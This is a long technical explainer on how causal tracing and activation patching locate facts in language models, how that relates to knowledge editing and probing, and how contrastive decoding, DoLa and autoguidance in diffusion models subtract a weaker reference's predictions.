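*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examined whether the peak in the middle layers depends on using noise. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They traced GPT-2 XL twice, once with a noised subject and once with the subject from the paired prompt, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time.

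Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping the subject produced a much weaker peak, whether measured by probabilities or by the logit gap between the two answers. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers.

The difference may be partly due to components that handle landmarks in general. Noise can reveal these components, but swapping one landmark for another misses them, just as the swap between Merkel and Biden misses components that handle politicians in general.

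Noise can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to missing information. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2-small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. On clean prompts, the attention heads called name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended in the same way with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers the name movers recovered the whole logit gap after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. A first-layer head that normally helps also appeared to do harm after noise.

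Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise also does not always produce the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, swapping numbers gave effects up to four times as concentrated as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two references gave nearly the same result. A researcher therefore can't correct a noise-based trace by assuming that its peaks are always too high.

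### How much noise, and how to measure recovery

When Meng and colleagues cut the noise to a third of their usual level, equal to the standard deviation of the embeddings, the model's answers hardly changed, so there was little to restore. The noise has to be strong enough to break the answer, but strong noise is also more likely to put the model in a state that did not occur in training. They got similar results with other noise distributions and when they noised an extra token. None of these checks replaced the subject with a real alternative, so they could not have revealed the difference that Zhang and Nanda found.

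The noise level can also change the size of an activation's indirect effect when the effect is measured in probability. Suppose only two answers are possible and restoring an activation raises the correct answer's logit by 3 relative to the other. If the correct answer's logit is 6 below the other's in the corrupted run, its probability rises from 0.2% to 4.7%. If it is 1.5 below, the probability rises from 18% to 82%. The indirect effect in probability is about 14 times as large in the second case, even though the change in logits is the same.

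Probabilities can also exaggerate the effect of restoring several layers together. Suppose the logit gap starts at −4 and five layers each add 1. Restoring each layer alone raises the probability by 2.9 points, for a total of about 15, while restoring all five together raises it by 71 points. In GPT-2 XL, using noise and probabilities, Zhang and Nanda found that joint restoration gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. Some excess remained when they measured logits, possibly because restoring neighbouring layers together keeps corrupted information from entering between them.

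The measure can even change which word seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens:

| Reference | Ratio, last to middle, by probability | Ratio, last to middle, by logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noised subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit gap as the measure, the middle tokens had a larger effect than the last one, which weakens the claim that the last token is special. Meng and colleagues had also found exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

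Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and logit gaps where possible. Probabilities can hide parts of the model that push against the right answer, because a probability of 3% in the corrupted run can fall by at most 3 points. A logit gap requires a second answer, which noise does not supply. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the second answer from a dataset. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares *Virginia* with *Milan*. This comparison is easy because an activation could widen the gap just by indicating that the road is in the United States.

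### Tracing a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, it should help researchers choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They traced each fact, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and measured how close the false answer's probability came to 100%.

The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and editing success. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, although editing methods succeed by changing layers 4–9.

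Average edit success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they reached the same conclusion when they measured how well an edit carried over to paraphrases and left other facts alone. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link between tracing and edit success was strongest when the edit trained the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt. They attribute this to the noised input, which suggests that a trace partly reflects how the model behaves under noise.

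These results undermine the inference that a fact is stored where restoration recovers the answer, because edits had been the main check on that inference. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle feed-forward block could hold any fact. If so, a block's ability to take in a new fact is weak evidence of where the old one was stored. ROME also searches for whatever output makes the model give the new answer, so it may succeed at a layer that normally contributes little.

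Wang and Veitch (2025) give a more extreme example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted whole-model training methods to find the best edit at a chosen place in the model. They found that the best edits at random places could be as effective as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the place encodes the behaviour.

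Causal tracing can still show where an activation carries enough information to restore the answer in a given corrupted run. The average finding about feed-forward blocks has held up better than the claim about where facts are stored. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early and late sites in all four models it traced. Gradient-based attribution and ablation of feed-forward blocks also pointed to the early site.

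Defenders of localisation also reply that Hase and colleagues tested the wrong way of finding facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes parts of a model that look a fact up from parts that turn it into an answer in the required format. The second kind are easy to find because they have a large direct effect on the logits. But if an edit changes only those parts, the model may still give the old answer when the question has another format, and a little retraining can bring the old answer back. Edits to the parts that look the fact up were more robust. This is a good reason to understand a mechanism before editing it and to judge edits by more than one prompt, but it does not justify choosing layers from a causal trace.

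### One fact, several routes

Recent work gives further reason to doubt that a fact is stored in a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The strongest layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the differences can't come from the fact being stored in a different place.

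Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a set of layers instead. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first copied the activation for her name from one layer into all later layers, to find the earliest layer whose activation still let the model answer *German*. Then they looked for earlier layers they could skip. They passed the name's activation directly from one layer to a later one, and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered *German*, it didn't need the skipped layers to process her name.

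They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer by which the fact is available | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps needed, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose route skips at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different working route | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The routes almost always had several steps, but two-thirds of those in LLaMA had no gaps, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. The alternative routes were longer and ended deeper in the network. Where they ended also depended on the reference. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own earlier activation instead of one for Gates, the alternative routes in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average, up from 13.9, though the number of steps hardly changed.

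Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their test shows that several layers are necessary, but as they acknowledge, a necessary layer may only convert the activation into a form that other layers can use. They use the same point to explain why editing and tracing give conflicting results. An edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

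*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the older interpretation. It adds heavy noise to a question, restores sets of parts, and takes a low score as a sign that those parts do not store factual information. But a set that holds only half of what the model needs could also get a low score.

### Stored, used and expressed

A model *stores* a fact if its weights contain enough information to identify the right answer. It *uses* the fact if its processing of a particular prompt depends on that information, and it *expresses* the fact if it gives the answer. None of these guarantees the others. LLaMA can reach a fact by a second route, but Hochman and colleagues do not know whether it ever takes that route in a normal run. A model can also express a fact it has not stored by copying a word from the question.

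Causal tracing mainly provides evidence about how a model uses a fact, and only under the chosen corruption. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, provide a different kind of evidence. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) notes that probes reveal little about how a property influences the model's predictions, which is one reason researchers turned to causal methods. But if neither the question nor the probe's training data contains the answer, a successful probe suggests that the information came from somewhere in the model's weights.

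*Inside-Out* uses a probe to look for facts that models store but do not express. It asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. It then compared how well external scores and an internal score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, while the internal score came from a probe trained on other questions.

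One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
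| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. It gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, but this definition of knowledge depends only on the order of the scores.

In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked answers better than any external score. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The size of this advantage also depends on which external score is the reference. The best external score always came from asking the model to check an answer. Llama's advantage would be considerably larger if measured against the probability of generating an answer.

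The probe was trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, an advantage the external scores lacked. Some of the gap could come from that training, which researchers can check with control tasks. *Inside-Out* reduces the risk by keeping the test facts out of the training data and using the model's own plausible mistakes as the incorrect answers.

For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates. The causal tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could not have found these unexpressed facts, because they included only prompts that the model already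 completed correctly.

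## Why would subtracting a weaker copy's predictions help?

A degraded run can also change what a model writes. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtract a small language model's scores from a large one's and use the difference to choose each token. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur, and the amateur is the reference.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities avoids this, but the text often drifts off topic. Small models have both problems more often than large ones, so Li and colleagues expected that subtracting the small model's scores from the large model's would favour whatever the large model does better.

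### The contrastive score

If *p_E* and *p_A* are the expert's and the amateur's probabilities for the next token *x*, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_E(x) - \log p_A(x) & \text{if } p_E(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_E(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition on the first line is the plausibility constraint. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token remains a candidate only if the expert assigns it at least a tenth of the probability it assigns to the most likely token.

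In an example adapted from their paper, a text has already named a man's birthplace in Hawaii, and the next token could be *Hawaii* again or the year *1961*. The expert's probability for *1961* and both probabilities for *NetMessage* are theirs, and the other numbers are made up:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Log difference | Passes the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hawaii* | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | yes |
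| *1961* | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | yes |
| *NetMessage* | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.5 | no |

Greedy decoding would repeat *Hawaii*. Contrastive decoding picks *1961*, to which the expert assigns ten times the probability that the amateur does. Without the constraint, it would pick *NetMessage*, because a tiny probability divided by a much smaller one is a large ratio. The constraint removes *NetMessage* because the expert gives it a probability below the cut-off, which is 0.05 here.

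The constraint also helps the method get easy choices right. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log difference is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations would score higher without the constraint. All the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01, far below the cut-off of 0.099, so the right ending is the only candidate left. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, the output's score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

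With the constraint in place, human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus sampling, a standard sampling method, 2.6 times as often as the reverse. Much of the benefit seems to come from penalising repetition. On Wikipedia passages, the expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for the real continuation, so a search for the most probable text would favour repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, at 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for the real continuation, but ordinary sampled text scored 0.59, almost the same as the real continuation.

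### How weak should the amateur be?

Within the GPT-2 family, Li and colleagues got the best text from the largest expert and the smallest amateur. Using the same model for both gave repetitive text, and an amateur larger than the expert made the output worse. But an amateur can also be too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. Its mistakes are too crude to have much in common with the expert's.

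They also varied the amateur's temperature, a number that divides its logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1 worked well. High temperatures brought the repetition back, because subtracting nearly flat predictions no longer penalises it.

Li and colleagues normally showed the amateur only the last token of the prompt, to reward text that stays connected to the rest of the prompt. When raters compared this with showing the amateur the whole prompt, they preferred the last-token version for coherence 42.4% of the time and the whole-prompt version 40.4%, almost no difference. But shortening the prompt changes what the subtraction measures, because the amateur then lacks information about the topic as well as ability.

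O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems with right answers. They work with the logits *s* and add a weight β:

$$s(x) = (1+\beta)\,s_E(x) - \beta\,s_A(x), \qquad p(x) \propto p_E(x)\left(\frac{p_E(x)}{p_A(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At β = 0 this is the expert alone, and larger values give the contrast more influence. (Many papers write α for this weight, but here α is the threshold in the plausibility constraint.)

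Their expert was LLaMA-65B, with 65 billion weights. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with β = 0.5 and different amateurs:

| Amateur | Share of training completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | – | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | all | 56.8% |
| 7 billion weights | all | 49.9% |
| 7 billion weights | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 billion weights | 10% | 57.0% |

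Using the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur did slight harm, while using early checkpoints of the same model helped as much as using the small one. Raising the subtraction weight β to 1 with the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur also lowered accuracy, to 44.6%, well below greedy decoding.

The plausibility constraint alone could produce some of the benefit, since it removes unlikely tokens. O'Brien and Lewis checked this by keeping the constraint and setting β to 0. When they sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the full method helped but the constraint alone did not. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) made the same check on models with about 100 million weights, and the full method again did better.

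Contrastive decoding made the expert worse at some things it does better than the amateur. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. Many correct answers were missing from the answer key, but a rough correction for this still left a gap of about two points. Accuracy on plain arithmetic also fell slightly. O'Brien and Lewis found that the model copied less text from the question under contrastive decoding, and they suggest this may be related to the better reasoning. A gain on maths problems is therefore poor evidence that the subtraction has isolated the expert's extra knowledge.

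### Extrapolating to a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. If a token's logit rises from a small model to a large one, it would probably rise further in an even larger model. Subtracting the small model's logit from the large model's extends that trend.

They write the contrastive logit as the expert's logit minus the amateur's logit divided by its temperature *T*. The theorem has two assumptions:

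- *T* is greater than 1.
- For every token, the logit is a straight-line function of the logarithm of model size, as long as the models belong to one family.

The proof takes a few lines. Write *s* for a model's size (its number of weights) and *L*(*s*) for a token's logit, so that

$$L(s) = a + b\log s$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the token and the text so far. Then

$$L(s_E) - \frac{1}{T}L(s_A) = \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\left[a + b\,\frac{T\log s_E - \log s_A}{T-1}\right]$$

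The square bracket has the same form as *L*(*s*), so it is the logit of a hypothetical model of size

$$s_H = \left(\frac{s_E^{\,T}}{s_A}\right)^{\frac{1}{T-1}} = s_E\left(\frac{s_E}{s_A}\right)^{\frac{1}{T-1}}$$

The factor in front is the same for every token, so it changes how flat the distribution is and leaves the ranking alone.

In one Pythia pair that Chang and colleagues used, the expert has 6.9 billion weights and the amateur has 70 million, so the expert is about 98.6 times as large. When the amateur's temperature *T* is 2, the hypothetical model is 98.6 times as large as the expert, with about 680 billion weights. Raising the temperature makes the extrapolation more cautious. At *T* = 4, the hypothetical model is about 4.6 times as large as the expert (the cube root of 98.6), with about 32 billion weights.

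These sizes follow from the straight-line assumption and do not mean that the pair performs like a model with 680 billion weights. Chang and colleagues think the assumption often fails, which would explain why the best temperature differs between tasks. The assumption also seems to fit the OPT family less well than Pythia, since contrastive decoding helped OPT less. The theorem requires a temperature above 1, so it does not cover the settings that Li and colleagues used, which were 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1 for OPT.

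The maths results from O'Brien and Lewis are another difficulty. In their version of the formula, the hypothetical size is *s_E*(*s_E*/*s_A*)^β. With β = 0.5, the 1.5-billion-weight amateur gives about 430 billion weights and the 7-billion-weight one about 200 billion. A model of 200 billion weights should still beat the 65-billion-weight expert, yet the fully trained 7-billion-weight amateur made the expert worse. Size also can't explain why early checkpoints of that amateur worked so well, because they are the same size as the finished model. One could also extrapolate over the amount of training, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

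The theorem gives a good reason to take both models from the same family. If the amateur had learned from different text, the subtraction would also exaggerate the differences between the two models' training texts. Chang and colleagues give the example of an amateur that mentions Biden more often than the expert does. Subtracting its predictions would push the output towards Trump, regardless of the facts.

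### When the obvious answer loses

Extrapolating in a straight line can also demote a correct answer that both models already favor, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to *Bees*. Both models give *Bees* a high probability, but only the expert also gives some probability to *Invertebrates*, a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly.

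With made-up probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Amateur | Expert | Score at *T* = 2 | Score at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bees* | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| *Invertebrates* | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.15 | −0.58 |

The scores use log-probabilities instead of logits, which shifts every token's score by the same amount. At *T* = 2, *Invertebrates* scores highest because its probability has risen a hundredfold, although the expert still gives *Bees* six times the probability. The plausibility constraint doesn't exclude *Invertebrates*, since its probability of 0.10 is above the cut-off of 0.06. At *T* = 4, the extrapolation is weaker and *Bees* scores highest.

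If obvious blindness is a real problem, contrastive decoding should help less when a question becomes easier. Chang and colleagues tested a Pythia expert on science questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt, and measured the perplexity of the correct answer, where lower is better. Contrastive decoding reduced perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74 without the facts, but only from 5.70 to 5.69 with them, even at the best temperature for each test.

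Their own method, asymptotic probability decoding, fits a curve to each token's *probability* across several model sizes and estimates where it levels off, so the probability of *Bees* can stay high without continuing to rise. This brought the perplexity down to 5.02 with the facts, where obvious blindness should do the most harm. Without them it was 7.77, no better than ordinary contrastive decoding.

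### The same errors, only stronger

Research on image generation has produced a different explanation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network called a denoiser predicts the clean picture. Guidance combines two such predictions, *D*₁ from the main model and *D*₀ from a weaker reference:

$$D_w = D_1 + (w-1)(D_1 - D_0)$$

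This has the same form as O'Brien and Lewis's formula, with *w* − 1 in place of β. In the usual version, classifier-free guidance, *D*₀ comes from the same network without the prompt or class label, so most people assumed that guidance works by strengthening the influence of the prompt.

In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue that guidance improves quality largely because the reference is a worse model. Their method, autoguidance, gives both models the same label and uses a smaller, less trained version of the main model as the reference. They expect the reference to make "broadly similar errors in the same regions, only stronger". The difference between the two models' predictions then points away from the errors they share.

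One such error is spreading probability too widely. Training heavily penalises a model for giving any training picture too little probability, so a model with limited capacity also gives probability to strange pictures that it cannot draw well. A weaker model spreads its probability even more widely.

A bell curve shows how the correction works. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The main model has learned a variance of 1.2 and the weaker one a variance of 1.5, both with the right mean. At *w* = 2, guidance corresponds to squaring the main model's density and dividing by the weaker one's. For bell curves, this means combining the inverses of the variances:

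$$\frac{2}{1.2} - \frac{1}{1.5} = 1$$

The result has a variance of exactly 1, better than either model. Now suppose the weaker model has a variance of 1.2 and a mean of 1. The subtraction leaves the variance at 1.2 and moves the mean to −1, so the main model keeps its old error and gains a new one. (Real diffusion sampling doesn't draw exactly from the combined density, as Karras and colleagues point out, so this is only an illustration.)

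They tested the idea by damaging a good image model, EDM2-S, in known ways. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The intact model scored 2.56.

| Damage to main model | Damage to reference | FID of main model | FID of reference | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
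| 10% more input noise | 20% more input noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

In both cases, subtracting a worse model's predictions undid nearly all the damage. When one model had dropout and the other had extra input noise, guidance gave no improvement at any weight. The reference therefore has to have the same kind of degradation as the main model.

The best weights were 2.25 for dropout and 2.00 for input noise. Values near 2 make sense if each additional 5% of dropout moves the prediction by the same amount, because going from 10% to 5% and then the same distance again leads to 0%, the intact model. This is the same straight-line extrapolation as in Chang and colleagues' theorem, with the amount of damage in place of model size. Both explanations need the reference and the full model to lie on a line that continues towards better predictions.

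That condition is harder to meet when the main model is intact. Extrapolating from 10% dropout through 0% leads to "minus 10% dropout", which doesn't correspond to any better model. Karras and colleagues report that guiding the intact model with artificially damaged copies "did not work at all". Guidance worked when the reference had the intact model's own shortcomings to a greater degree. A reference one size smaller, with a sixteenth of the training, improved FID from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for classifier-free guidance. Reducing only the training gave 1.51 and reducing only the size gave 2.13, so less training was the more useful weakness, much as it was for the LLaMA amateurs.

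### Damaging a copy at run time

Training or storing a second model is inconvenient, so researchers keep trying to make a weak copy from the main model as it runs. Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, ran the intact EDM2-S twice at each step, once normally and once with 10% dropout. They call dropout the ultimate compatible degradation, since both runs use the same weights.

Gu and Hou's results do not support this. FID was 2.57 with guidance and 2.56 without it. Guidance also worsened the score on a related measure, which uses a different image network, from 68.64 to 90.05 (lower is better on both). An unguided model achieves nearly the same FID with half the computation, yet Gu and Hou treat the unchanged FID as proof that the idea is viable. As their formula is written, the weakest guidance they tried corresponds to *w* = 2 in Karras and colleagues' formula, so weaker guidance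 might have done less harm.

Other ways of damaging a copy may work better. In *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) skip about 10% of a network's blocks at random and add the resulting difference in predictions to classifier-free guidance. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score from 30.48 to 31.09 on a benchmark that estimates which pictures people prefer. A network with missing blocks may resemble a shallower network, and a real model could have that weakness. But the researchers also exclude the most important blocks from skipping, so the method depends partly on choosing which blocks can be skipped.

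In language models, the evidence on dropout is mixed. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) made the amateur by applying dropout to the expert, and found that rates of 20% to 40% worked best in most cases. Storing the amateur's weights at lower numerical precision did not reliably help. In the experiments with 100-million-weight models, the best amateur was a very early checkpoint, and dropout copies did not consistently match it. Using a small amateur is also risky. *EpiCoDe* (2025) paired fine-tuned Qwen2 models of different sizes, and in two runs on maths problems accuracy fell from about 57% to about 16%.

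Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, found that even an early checkpoint can be too good to serve as the reference. They applied autoguidance to diffusion language models, which produce all the tokens of a text together by removing noise. Early in training, these models repeat the same phrases endlessly. The variety of their text then rises steeply, and its quality improves slowly after that. Checkpoints from before the rise worked as references. Every later one they tried made the output collapse, even though later checkpoints resemble the finished model more closely.

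Subtracting the predictions of a reference that mostly repeats itself makes the sampler avoid repetition, and much of the benefit in Li and colleagues' experiments seemed to come from this. It is less clear that such a reference makes the same errors as the finished model, only more strongly. Dilip and colleagues say that it is not fully understood why guidance works.

### Better pictures from worse predictions

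Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, challenge the idea that guidance corrects errors. If it did, the guided prediction should be closer to the clean picture than the unguided one. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, the recommended guidance weight made the prediction error larger at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models they tested, the error was lowest at a weight of 1 or less, which means no extrapolation.

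Their alternative starts from what a denoiser learns. Training rewards it for predicting the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one, and averages vary less than real pictures do. Suppose a noisy input could equally well come from a clean value of −1 or +1. The best prediction is 0, which is not a possible picture. Suppose also that imperfect training leaves the main model at 0.1 and the reference at −0.1. Guidance with *w* = 5.5 gives

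$$0.1 + 4.5 \times 0.2 = 1$$

The average squared error has doubled, from about 1 to 2, but the prediction is now a possible picture. Extrapolating the other way, with *w* = −4.5, gives −1, which is equally good. Values of *w* between 0 and 1 give predictions near the useless average.

Backour and colleagues use this to choose the guidance weight, picking the one at which guided predictions vary as much as the data. Their rule gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the recommended weight is 7.5, and it ranks eleven image, video, audio and motion models in nearly the same order as their recommended weights do. They also found pairs of models in which each improves when guided away from the other, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, which were trained on different pictures. Two models cannot each be the weaker copy of the other, so shared errors alone do not explain the result.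 Not every pair behaves this way, and the researchers do not know what distinguishes those that do.

The damaged pairs that Karras and colleagues tested are good evidence that compatibility matters. But FID is calculated over a whole set of images, so a return to 2.55 does not prove that each prediction moved back towards the intact model's. Better output is therefore weaker evidence about what the subtraction removed than it first seems.

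*Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that autoguidance also combines every difference between the two models, and proposes removing one learned component from the model to get a narrower contrast. The same concern applies to DoLa, which uses an early exit as the amateur, to PruneCD, which uses a pruned copy, and to visual contrastive decoding, which degrades the input image.

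### What a flat reference does

An amateur that knows nothing gives every token the same logit, *c*. Its probabilities are all 1/*V*, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the original score, this gives

$$\log p_E(x) - \log\frac{1}{V} = \log p_E(x) + \log V$$

Every token's score rises by the same amount, so the ranking is the expert's own. Li and colleagues note that contrastive decoding then becomes a search for the most probable text. (For summarisation, a flat amateur even beat a small trained one, probably because the summaries that the small model favoured were already good.)

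In the weighted version, the constant drops out in the softmax:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\beta)\,s_E(x) - \beta c\big] \propto p_E(x)^{1+\beta}$$

This is the expert at a temperature of 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, for example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, a sharper distribution in the same order. Greedy decoding would produce identical text, but sampling would pick the top token more often, so accuracy could improve even though the reference contributed no information.

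A reference doesn't have to be flat for this to happen. Suppose the amateur's logits are a scaled copy of the expert's, *s_A* = *k s_E* + *c*. Then

$$(1+\beta)\,s_E - \beta s_A = (1 + \beta - \beta k)\,s_E - \beta c$$

If *k* is between 0 and 1, the amateur is a less confident copy of the expert, and the subtraction again only sharpens. At *k* = 1, the subtraction changes nothing. If *k* is so large that the factor becomes negative, the whole ranking reverses. Otherwise, only the part of the amateur's logits that is not proportional to the expert's can change the order of the tokens.

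Something similar happens with pictures. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) splits the autoguidance difference at each position into a part parallel to the main model's prediction and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part, which only makes the prediction larger or smaller, accounts for 50–60% of the difference's length. At high weights, it oversaturates the pictures' colours.

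Researchers who sample their text should therefore compare contrastive decoding with the expert alone at a lower temperature, because some of the apparent benefit may come from sharpening. Sharpening cannot explain the rise from 51.0% to 56.8% on maths problems, since O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding for both figures. The small amateur must have changed which tokens ranked highest.

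## Does an early exit or a pruned copy make the better reference?

A language model can serve as its own amateur in contrastive decoding, either through an early exit (a prediction read from a middle layer) or as a pruned copy that skips some layers and runs the rest. *The Benefits of Bad Advice* (Gera, Friedman and colleagues) contrasts upper and lower layers, but its method requires training extra prediction heads for the lower ones. DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), the best-known method of this kind, needs no training.

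### How DoLa chooses a token

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, run the model once and keep the activation *hⱼ* that each layer *j* produces at the current position. Normally only the last layer's activation goes through the final scoring step φ, which turns it into logits. DoLa applies the same step to earlier layers:

$$q_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_j)\big)_x$$

This is called an intermediate readout. It can give sensible predictions because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so activations change gradually.

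For each new token, DoLa compares the last layer's prediction *q_N* with the readouts from a range of candidate layers. It picks the layer *M* whose readout differs most from *q_N*, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they share no tokens. Each token's score is then log *q_N*(*x*) − log *q_M*(*x*), subject to the usual plausibility constraint.

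The premise is that factual information enters in the later layers, after the model has settled grammar and common associations. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. *Seattle* has a similar probability throughout the network, while the correct answer, *Olympia*, gains probability in the upper layers. The table uses made-up numbers to compare a useful early layer with one that gives all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary the same probability:

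| Token | Last layer | Useful early layer | Score with useful layer | Score with flat layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seattle* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 11.07 |
| *Olympia* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 10.84 |
| *Tacoma* | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | 9.46 |

Subtracting the useful layer makes *Olympia* the winner. Subtracting the flat one leaves *Seattle* in front.

### The original results and their controls

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers judged both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.0% for the largest model and fell from 10.8% to 10.5% for the smallest.

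They also found some direct support for the premise. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its readouts for the name and the year kept changing until the last few layers, while its readouts for words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle of the network.

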